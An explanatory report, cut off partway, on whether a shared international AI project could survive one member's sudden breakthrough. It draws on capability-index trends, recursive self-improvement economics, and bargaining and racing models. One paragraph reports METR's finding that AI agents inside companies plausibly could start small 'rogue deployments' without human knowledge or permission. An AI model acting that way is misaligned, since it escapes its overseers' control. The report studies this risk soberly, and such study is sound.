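# Would an international AI project survive a sudden breakthrough by one member?

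## What is a shared international AI project, and what counts as a breakthrough?

A shared international AI project is an organisation or arrangement through which several states develop the most capable AI together, or keep its development under common control. Advocates hope to split the cost, ease a race that gives each developer reason to skimp on safety, and keep any one government from controlling the result. No such project operates at the frontier of AI today, so predictions about whether one would survive a sudden breakthrough by one member have to rely on theory, older joint ventures in fields such as nuclear and space technology, and the pace of AI progress so far.

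### Frontier AI, compute and model weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, so a model that qualified two years ago may not qualify now. A general-purpose system handles many kinds of work, such as writing software or analysing documents, whereas a narrow one might only read X-rays. Much of the debate is about possible future systems called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AGI as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as proficiently as the most competent humans, and superintelligence as something far more capable again. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, uses a stricter definition of AGI, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful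 tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

Developers make a frontier model in a training run, passing enormous quantities of data through a network of numbers that software adjusts little by little until the outputs improve. Compute means the chips and data centres that train the model and later run it for users. It is expensive and concentrated. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of global AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if trends hold. That is a rough extrapolation, but it helps to explain why mid-sized countries consider pooling their resources.

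A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who copies them effectively has the model. Some developers give their weights away, and users can download these "open-weight" models and run them on their own hardware (CNA, *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*). Most of the proposals below would instead guard the weights closely.

If the partners quarrelled, the project's compute would be in data centres that are fixed in place. The host state can seize a data centre, and the other partners can inspect it, cut it off or, in the extreme, bomb it. Model weights are a file, so a departing member could take a copy and leave the others with theirs, and a thief might copy them without anyone noticing.

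### Three types of project

The best-known type is a joint laboratory run by several states, usually called a "CERN for AI". CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded in 1954 to pool expertise and resources on a scale no single country could manage, according to the British policy institute Chatham House. In 2023, TIME's essay *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* proposed an early example for AI, the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC). MAGIC would be the world's only facility for high-risk research on advanced AI, and the law would forbid anyone else to do such research.

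*Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American policy institute RAND, reviews the history of CERN and existing proposals and identifies five different concepts of what a "CERN for AI" might be. It finds "numerous overlapping and competing descriptions" of the organization's functions and no consistent opinion about its form or purpose. It suggests assessing each concept with Porter's five forces model, a business strategy tool normally used to judge how attractive an industry is, to see which would deliver the most value and which would be hardest to coordinate.

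An earlier and separate classification, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), goes by technical objective and shows how far apart the versions can lie. A CERN for AI could:

- provide computing resources for any large AI research project;
- train frontier models, safely and for widely shared benefit;
- apply AI to public goods such as clean energy or medical research;
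- study how to understand and control the behaviour of AI systems.

Here, a shared project means a laboratory that trains frontier models, because if a member made a striking discovery at an institute for medical AI, its partners would have little to fear from it. Frontier laboratories also differ in whether they exist alongside their members' own efforts or replace them. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses "CERN for AI" to mean a merger of frontier efforts into one highly secure project, which is close to MAGIC and very different from a shared computing centre.

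The comparison with CERN also makes the idea look somewhat better than it is. CERN's founders confined it to fundamental research, and a member whose physicists saw a new particle first gained no power over the others. An AI laboratory would produce something that a member could use against its partners.

A second type is a joint company or consortium, in which states own the technology as shareholders. Forethought's proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the consortium through which governments jointly owned communications satellites. Members would buy equity, which would determine their votes, and the organisation would contract development out to one or more AI companies. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) uses the European aircraft maker as a model for countries that want an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers.

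Under a joint regime over national laboratories, by contrast, members don't need a shared laboratory. Each state or company keeps its own developers, and the states agree on limits and on ways to check that everyone observes them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names two models for such a regime: the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts who may have nuclear weapons. The types can coexist, and the same work also proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and Western AI companies that would build large computing clusters and carry out frontier training runs.

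### What exists at the end of 2026

The nearest thing to a joint laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory launched on 2 December 2026 by Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. According to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the first phase will have more than €1 billion, of which private partners including the chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, which is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

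Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a two-layer structure. The states will pool their computing capacity in a public consortium, which will be the laboratory's shareholder. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027. The founders have not yet appointed a director or settled the terms on which the laboratory will publish its models.

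Whether EFAI is a frontier project depends on how "frontier" is defined. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls it a lab for frontier AI models. The official announcement emphasizes work beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and Libnanews lists models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science among the lab's intended subjects. EFAI's resources are small by industry standards. In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced 100 billion dollars for American data centres through their Stargate venture, a figure that the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* cites to show what Europe is competing with. EFAI may still produce important research, but it is not yet a test of what happens when one partner gets far ahead of the others, because its members are close allies, their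 own AI companies carry on as before, and none of them is near the lead in compute.

Earlier European comparisons to CERN should not be taken too literally. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the Commission, said in Paris in February 2025 that Europe wanted to repeat CERN's success, and the EU set aside billions for large data centres called AI gigafactories. A Commission spokesperson then told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the reference to CERN was symbolic and that the initiative was meant for EU countries. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a critical viewpoint in Science Business, contrasts such plans with CERN, which twelve states founded by a binding treaty. CERN does work on AI, but in its own field. CNA reports that CERN and the French company Mistral are building a model that will learn from particle collisions.

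Cooperation on testing and assessment involves more members but has a narrower task. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, points to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which grew out of the series of international AI summits, and to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 researchers, who have a mandate from all 193 member states, published their first assessment in July 2026. A UN Global Dialogue on AI is supposed to turn such findings into direction for policymakers. These bodies can give governments a shared understanding of what AI systems do, but they do not own frontier models or decide who may train them.

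Rival powers have no joint frontier AI project, though the United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, an opinion that other designers seem to plan around. Forethought leaves China out of the founding membership of its proposed consortium on the presumption that Washington would refuse, but encourages China to join later. The detailed proposals for joint development therefore tend to describe a bloc of allies around a dominant United States. The member most likely to pull ahead is then also the one whose departure would most damage the project, and the most powerful competitor may be outside it.

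### Where a breakthrough can occur

A breakthrough here means an advance large and fast enough to change what the participants expect about their relative power. The leader is the participant ahead in capability, and a follower is any participant behind it. The definition refers to expectations because states act on them, and in AI they are hard to base on solid evidence. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, can't easily be counted, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same new model and disagree about whether it was an important advance. An advance that stays secret changes only the leader's expectations, at least for a time.

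It also matters where the advance happens. If it happens inside the project, in the common laboratory or at its contractor, every member has a claim to the result, and staff from several countries will probably know of it early. Physical control remains in doubt, because one partner could seize the common property or shut the others out of it. Forethought considers the case in which the United States takes over the data centres on its territory once they have produced AGI. To guard against this, it proposes splitting the encryption of the weights among the founders and giving each of them access to a kill switch.

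A breakthrough in a member's own national or corporate programme raises a different problem, because that member already has everything it needs. It doesn't need to seize anything, and it can keep the advance secret or decline to share it. The Forethought and MAGIC proposals would both ban frontier training outside the project, so such an advance would be a breach, but the other members would have to detect it. EFAI has no such ban, so a French company that leapt ahead next year would not break any promise to Germany. Under a joint regime over national laboratories, nearly every breakthrough would be of this kind, because all development happens in those laboratories. The other members would then have to work out whether the advance came from permitted research or from cheating, which may be unclear even to an honest inspector.

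The breakthrough could also come from a state outside the project. All the members would then be behind, and none would have betrayed the others. They may respond by pooling more resources, or they may conclude that the project's procedures slowed them down. Forethought lists bureaucracy, and the resulting risk of falling behind competitors, among the drawbacks of an international project compared with a purely American one. A strong member could decide that it would progress faster alone, and a weak one could seek a deal with the new leader.

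### Breakout, and how far it might lead

Breakout is a member's dash to a decisive capability, either in breach of the agreement or after leaving it. The term comes from nuclear arms control. Breakout time is how long the member would need to reach the capability after deciding to break out. Detection lag is the time between a hidden advance and when the others learn of it. Breakout time minus detection lag is the time the others have to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a dash would take nine months. If the others noticed after five, they would have four months to agree on a response and carry it out. If they noticed only after ten, the member would already have the capability. A breakthrough can greatly shorten the time to respond, because a member that has already made most of the progress within the rules needs only a short dash to finish.

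The fear that the interval could shrink to almost nothing rests largely on the idea of an intelligence explosion, very fast progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which AI helps with AI engineering and research, producing systems that are better at building their successors, possibly with improvements in chips and chip manufacturing adding to the effect. They argue that coding agents, AI programs that write and test software by themselves, may already show the loop's early stages. They also report the main reason for doubt, which is that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much in the world. Forethought illustrates the scale that believers have in mind with a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year, which would let developers get the same performance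 from 1/100,000 of the computation.

Such a process might eventually produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others. Rendall and colleagues review ways that AI might cancel a nuclear deterrent, such as finding an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers or creating an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such approaches even against a superintelligence. Other analysts expect spies to erase any lead quickly. The dispute is far from settled, but it may matter less to the survival of a shared project than it seems to. Rendall and colleagues observe that the fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified. Partners in a project could likewise fall out over an advantage that none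 of them would ever have gained.

A breakthrough can destroy the project in two ways. First, the leader may leave, openly or in secret, because it now expects to do better alone. International relations scholars would call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep it. Second, the followers may act against the leader because they fear it will leave, even if it fully intends to stay. They might withhold chips, switch off shared data centres, or take preventive action, meaning sabotage or attack to stop a rival before it becomes stronger.

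## How sudden could an advance be, and would others see it?

Averaged over many tests, AI has improved at a fairly even pace for the past two years, but on some individual tests it has gone from near-total failure to a good score in six months. Whether a government thinks its partner has made a breakthrough may depend on whether it watches the average or individual tests. Either way, it sees only what developers release or show to outsiders.

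### A steady average and sudden jumps

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, the best score has risen at a nearly constant rate of 14 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch estimates that the pace increased in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) rates OpenAI's model of that name at 167, which makes the rise since GPT-5 about 16 points a year.

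The series of record-setting models behind this trend contains few leaps. The largest came at the start, when OpenAI's o1 scored six points more than a model from three months earlier. Up to mid-2026, no later record-holder beat its predecessor by much more than three points, which is less than three months of ordinary progress.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 give a very different impression. This test puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve, and leaves it to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. By September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard set-up, which is the fair comparison. It scored 99.9% the same day with software features OpenAI had designed to help it manage its working memory.

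Yet Astra's score on the index was not unusual. Extending Epoch's trend line to the day of its release gives an expected score of 165.3, so the model was less than two points, or about six weeks, ahead of the trend. Both measurements can be right. Scores on a single test tend to stay near zero while models lack some skill that most of the problems require. They climb quickly once models have it, then flatten because there is little left to gain. An index averages over tests at different stages of this climb, so a jump on one test barely changes it.

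A worried government needs the index to judge who is ahead in general, but it should probably worry more about the single tests. It usually fears a particular ability, such as breaking into a defended network, which could go from useless to usable within months while the average rises slowly. A leap on a secret test of cyberattacks would have obvious military significance, unlike a similar leap on a puzzle test, and other governments might not hear of it. Moderate surprises are possible on the index too. Epoch's 90% range for the next record-setting model extends about five points above the trend, so a model could arrive four months early and still look like ordinary variation.

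OpenAI no longer expects AGI to arrive in one dramatic moment and now expects steady, incremental improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Progress so far fits that view, though OpenAI also has a commercial interest in it because the company makes its money by selling each improvement.

### How far ahead is the leader?

Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months through the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own tests to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier.

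By the summer the gap looked narrower. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on Epoch's index in July, a level that American models had passed in March. That is a lag of a little over four months, but given the margin of error on Kimi K3's score alone, it could be anywhere from three to seven months. General scores can also hide differences between fields. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found that the model was significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks.

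Analysts also disagree about whether the gap between US and Chinese models is narrowing or widening. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese model was 3% behind the best US model on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, with a score of 81.1 against 83.4. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year. However, a percentage gap doesn't show how many months behind a model is, and scores bunch together as models near the top of a test. Less than eight weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

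Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Any state, including one that left a shared project or was expelled from it, could therefore download a model a few months behind the best, provided that developers kept publishing such models and the state had the chips to run them. Epoch also puts the gap at eight index points, which at the current trend is closer to seven months than four, so the conversion between points and months is rough.

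For a shared project, the gap between the United States and its allies may matter more than the gap with China. The strongest model in Epoch's list from Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known independent developer, was released in April 2026 and scored 142.5. OpenAI had reached that level in December 2024, so Mistral was at least a year behind, even allowing for the error in its score. The likely founding members of an American-led project would therefore start further apart in AI capability than the United States and China are.

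A lead in months means something different if progress speeds up. The table below applies the seven-month average to two simple cases. In the first, only the leader accelerates, and the follower continues at the old pace for seven months. In the second, both accelerate on the same day.

| Speed-up | Gap after seven months if only the leader accelerates | Leader's head start if both accelerate |
|---|---|---|
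| None | 7 months of ordinary progress (about 8 points) | 7 months |
| 2 times | 14 months (about 16 points) | 3.5 months |
| 5 times | 35 months (about 41 points) | 6 weeks |
| 10 times | 70 months (about 82 points) | 3 weeks |

Forty-one points is about the distance from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to GPT-6 Astra, which took three and a half years because progress was slower at first. A follower that started seven months behind would end up almost three years behind at today's ordinary pace, if it could neither copy the leader's methods nor steal the model. In the second case, the gap in capability stays at eight points, but everyone would have much less time to notice a new ability, argue about it and respond before the next one arrived. These estimates hold only if the index still measures something sensible far beyond its present range, which is doubtful for the last row.

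### Would automated research speed itself up?

The argument for expecting such a speed-up is that automated research compounds, and this feedback loop underlies the idea of an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. Each new idea may be harder to find than the last, or research may run short of something AI can't supply.

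Their test is whether the acceleration could sustain itself, meaning that AI alone would keep speeding up progress even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their simplest calibrated model this happens when

return to research × research gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. The paper sets it at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources used to improve them have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, on a scale where capability is the exponential of Epoch's index. The middle term is the least certain, but given the other two, it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

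To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when AI had almost no effect on productivity. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Using 9% in the formula gives a product of about 0.6. Very roughly, a 10% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 6%, then to less than 4%, and the gains would shrink toward zero unless people kept adding researchers and chips.

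The fourfold figure is a self-assessment that the paper says is very likely too high, so the true return could be even lower. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If one of the two doublings in productivity came with the last five points, the return over those points would be about 15%. The paper also says that feedback appears to be strengthening, and it does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. It cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally grew 100-fold in six months, and an Anthropic comparison in which a model's research decisions beat those of human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's models.

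Compute is the main reason to expect a limit on how sudden an advance could be. A new idea for training AI usually needs an experiment, and experiments need chips. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Even a thousand automated researchers would have to share the same data centres. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in larger training runs, so they would have to wait for more hardware. This favours whoever has the most compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

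Cunningham and colleagues describe a possibility between an explosion and no effect, which they call a growth spurt. If training requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient, even if that process no longer needs any compute. Further progress would then depend on improving the other process. The spurt might also be narrow, with AI becoming far better at mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answers, but not at messier work.

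Forecasts differ widely. In August 2025, the median expert in a survey that the paper cites gave a 20% chance that the growth of "effective compute", which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance at 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, and Clark's could come true without a lasting acceleration.

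A shared project could come under severe strain well short of an explosion. A fivefold spurt that ended after seven months would still produce the 35-month gap in the table if the followers missed it. Developers also mostly keep private the figures that would reveal such a spurt. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of developers' research spending goes on running AI models, and had to leave that term out of their estimate.

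### What happens inside the companies

Epoch dates models by their release, so the gap it measures leaves out the time developers have models before releasing them. If an American company used its best model internally for four months before release, and a Chinese company released its own immediately, a measured lead of seven months would really be eleven. The difference could be larger for a system that was good at AI research, since its owner might gain more by using it than by selling access to it. But competition pushes companies to release models sooner. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, noted in 2025 that companies often gave external testers days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held a finished model for many months. A shared project that ended commercial competition might remove one of the pressures that currently make advances visible.

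*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most thorough outside look at internal models so far. It was written by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers. They also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies approved which private facts it could disclose.

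METR studied whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not to make them very hard to shut down. Because the report addresses safety, it is less useful to a government that wants to know who is ahead. METR says it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies, on capabilities or safety. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR marked redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

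Another weakness is that the assessment covered only one month, and METR tentatively planned the next for late 2026. An advance in April could have gone unexamined for longer than the average American lead over China. The assessment also included no Chinese developers.

Permanent observers would help others see an advance sooner. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

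What embedded evaluators could see would depend on their terms of access. With good access, they could test a model as soon as staff began to use it, track how much research AI systems were doing, and collect the spending figures that economists lack. They might notice a burst of progress months before a product revealed it. They couldn't see projects that the company hid from them, projects in government laboratories, or work at developers that hadn't pledged to admit evaluators. A company could also promise to admit evaluators without promising to inform foreign governments, so an evaluator bound by confidentiality could know about a breakthrough while every other member of a shared project was unaware of it.

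### Is not knowing the greater danger?

Some argue that this uncertainty is more dangerous than the advance itself. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps applies the security dilemma to AI. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety frighten others, who cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. She argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because its progress is so hard to see from outside. The longer states remain in an uncertain "pre-AGI zone", the more chances they have to assume the worst, and striking early can come to seem rational. She concludes that a faster race could be safer if rivals can follow one another's progress. Once AGI existed, it might also help governments foresee how an opponent would react in a crisis.

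Kreps assumes moderate transparency, such as published test results and visible signs of how much compute a developer is using. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens up can lose out to one that doesn't. Her historical example, the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, also fits her conclusion poorly. Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other during those crises even though the atomic bomb had already arrived, so the breakthrough evidently had not resolved the uncertainty.

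Brundage, in the same collection, sees speed itself as the danger. Companies in a close race cut corners on safety and security, and the three leading developers' own policies allow them to relax safeguards if others do. He and Kreps also disagree about how long the ambiguous period will last. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, in which case there would be little to gain by hurrying.

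Better information might not calm governments. The political scientist Karl Mueller argues in the collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever the technical facts. For example, Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or about to win, even though tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind. When she asked how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer.

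Still, a shared project could provide, without a race, the modest transparency Kreps assumes, and partners could make it a condition of membership. It would reduce false alarms, which matters a good deal when a normal new model can look like a breakthrough on one test. It would help less when a partner really has pulled ahead, because a follower that knows this has less reason to wait for better evidence than one that only suspects it.

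## Why might the member that pulls ahead leave?

States would agree on the terms of a shared project before they knew who would benefit most. After a breakthrough, the leader might be able to gain far more alone than under those terms, and its partners would know this. Political scientists have studied the same problem between states close to war, and economists have recently modeled it among AI developers.

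### The commitment problem

War is expensive, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should be able to settle on similar terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that states hide their strength or exaggerate their willingness to fight. Another is the commitment problem, which arises because no higher authority can hold a state to a promise it will later have reason to break.

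A small example shows how this could break up an AI project. Suppose two members share benefits worth 100 a year. Splitting up would destroy a tenth of this through duplicated data centres, lost staff and retaliation. Today each member would have an even chance of getting the remaining 90. A split is therefore worth 45 a year to each on average, so both accept a 50-50 division of the full 100.

Now suppose both learn that one of them will make a breakthrough within a year and would then be sure to win any quarrel. After the breakthrough, that member could take 90 by leaving, so it would no longer accept 50. Its partner could keep it in the project only by giving it 90 and keeping 10.

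The partner could instead force a split now, while the chances are still even. The future leader could not prevent this even by handing over the entire 100 in the first year. After three years, the partner would have 120 from waiting (100, then 10 and 10) but could expect 135 from splitting at once. Each further year adds 35 to the difference. Both would be better off than with an immediate split if the leader kept to 50-50 after its breakthrough, but the leader would have to give up 40 a year, and the partner has no reason to believe it would do so.

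Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition for such failures. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides save by not fighting. For patient states and a single shift in power, this happens when

shift in the leader's chance of winning × share that survives a fight > share that a fight destroys.

In the example, the leader's chance rises from 50% to 100%, so the left side is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, well above 0.1. The bargain would have survived a shift of up to about 11 percentage points. Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargains to break down, so a sudden breakthrough is more dangerous to a shared project than its members' ordinary gains and setbacks.

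In Fearon's account, neither state has to be greedy or badly informed. Both understand each other's motives perfectly, and the weakening one attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. His main example is 1914. German leaders worried that as Russia grew stronger, it could push harder in the Balkans even if it never attacked Germany. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it was the only cause.

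The theory also suggests that the leader might not leave. The leader would lose something by leaving, so if it can credibly threaten to go, it would rather stay and demand better terms. The project could formally survive while one member took 90% of the benefits. An actual break-up is more likely before the leader pulls ahead, when the followers can foresee its advantage and are still strong enough to respond.

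### Giving some of the advantage away

Fearon points out a partial remedy, which is that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of its new strength because this may save it from being attacked. European powers used to do something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains.

AI seems well suited to this because model weights, unlike a province, can be copied almost for free. A leader could simply give its partners the new model. But they would still need enough chips to run it and staff who could improve it, and each extra copy would give thieves another target. Compute would be easier to hand over in stages, one data centre at a time. This could help, because Powell shows that states bargaining over a source of power can avoid fighting as long as each concession shifts power only slightly. A concession that shifts power a lot at once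 is dangerous, and handing over the weights might do that.

A leader that intends to behave well also has to convince the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts earlier models of signalling to a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The leader sends a signal, and its rival, which doesn't know how restrained the leader is, decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If the rival doesn't, the leader gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. A signal that requires no sacrifice would be useless, since a leader that planned to exploit its advantage would send it too. Admitting inspectors or giving up control of some data centres would be more convincing, because a leader with bad intentions would lose more by doing so.

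*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence. It reasons by analogy with earlier wars, and partners in a project would have more ways to compensate one another than enemies do.

### What could hold the leader in?

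Theorists have studied fear of an accident more than any other force. Rendall and colleagues warn that in an AI arms race humanity could lose control of AI altogether, which would be as bad for the winner as for everyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. It describes a disagreement about whether they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, or a trust dilemma, in which each would rather pause if it is confident that the other will too. The paper credits Katzke, Futerman and Young with arguing that AI is a trust dilemma, because racing makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely.

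If they are right, a shared project could hold together simply by giving its members that confidence. But a leader that fears accidents may still leave. It might think its partners are careless, or that their staff will leak the weights, and decide the technology would be safer under its sole control.

The leader may also need its partners' chips, money and talent. AI that can do research would make foreign researchers easier to replace, and investors would be eager to fund whoever owned it. But chips would probably become more valuable, since automated research would still depend on them. Some members also depend on their partners much more than others do. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, would lose much less by leaving than a European country would.

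Legitimacy is harder to assess. Other countries may accept powerful AI more readily from an organisation they help to govern than from a single foreign state, and a leading member that left would damage its reputation as a partner in trade and defence. Legitimacy and reputation could matter a good deal to a government that relies on its allies, but would matter less to one that expected the breakthrough to make it the strongest state in the world, or whose voters resented the project.

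Finally, the leader may fear retaliation from the other members. This fear is strongest before the leader has turned its advance into something that protects it. The leader might stay in the project as a result, but it could just as easily keep the advance secret until the others could no longer respond.

### When does fear of disaster produce restraint?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when fear of an accident would be enough by itself. They model two companies competing for profit, rather than states or members of a shared project, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

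Each company has a level of capability, which it can raise at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant fraction g of that maximum speed. There is no danger while the more capable company, the leader, is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which such a disaster arrives, depends only on the leader's position. It either stays constant or grows as the leader gets further above the threshold. A system above the threshold remains dangerous even if its owner stops improving it.

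A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability rises. Because α is larger than β, both companies gain if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r.

The companies can race, which means developing at maximum speed, or they can pace, which means advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1−g)(α−β), but they have to accept the hazard. Pacing is better for both when the hazard is higher than this gain. A company whose rival races regardless gives up more by slowing down, namely (1−g)α, because it falls behind as well. These two numbers divide the possibilities into three regions:

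| Hazard | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Racing only |
| Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1−g)α | Pacing only |

An outcome is stable here if neither company could do better by changing its plan while the other kept its own. When the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

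In the middle region, both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a company slightly ahead considers letting its rival catch up. If the rival would keep racing anyway, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the leader races even though the difference is only about 1.5%. If the rival would start pacing after catching up, the leader would wait. A shared project could be most useful in this region because it gives members a reason to expect restraint from one another.

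Safety research changes the boundaries. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If a joint safety programme raised g to 0.8, they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.6, the companies might have ended up racing before the programme, but only pacing would be stable after it.

### How quickly must the others find out?

So far, each company can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time L, the detection lag, and generates profits and risk only once the company deploys it. Both companies pace until one discovers that the other has cheated, and then both race.

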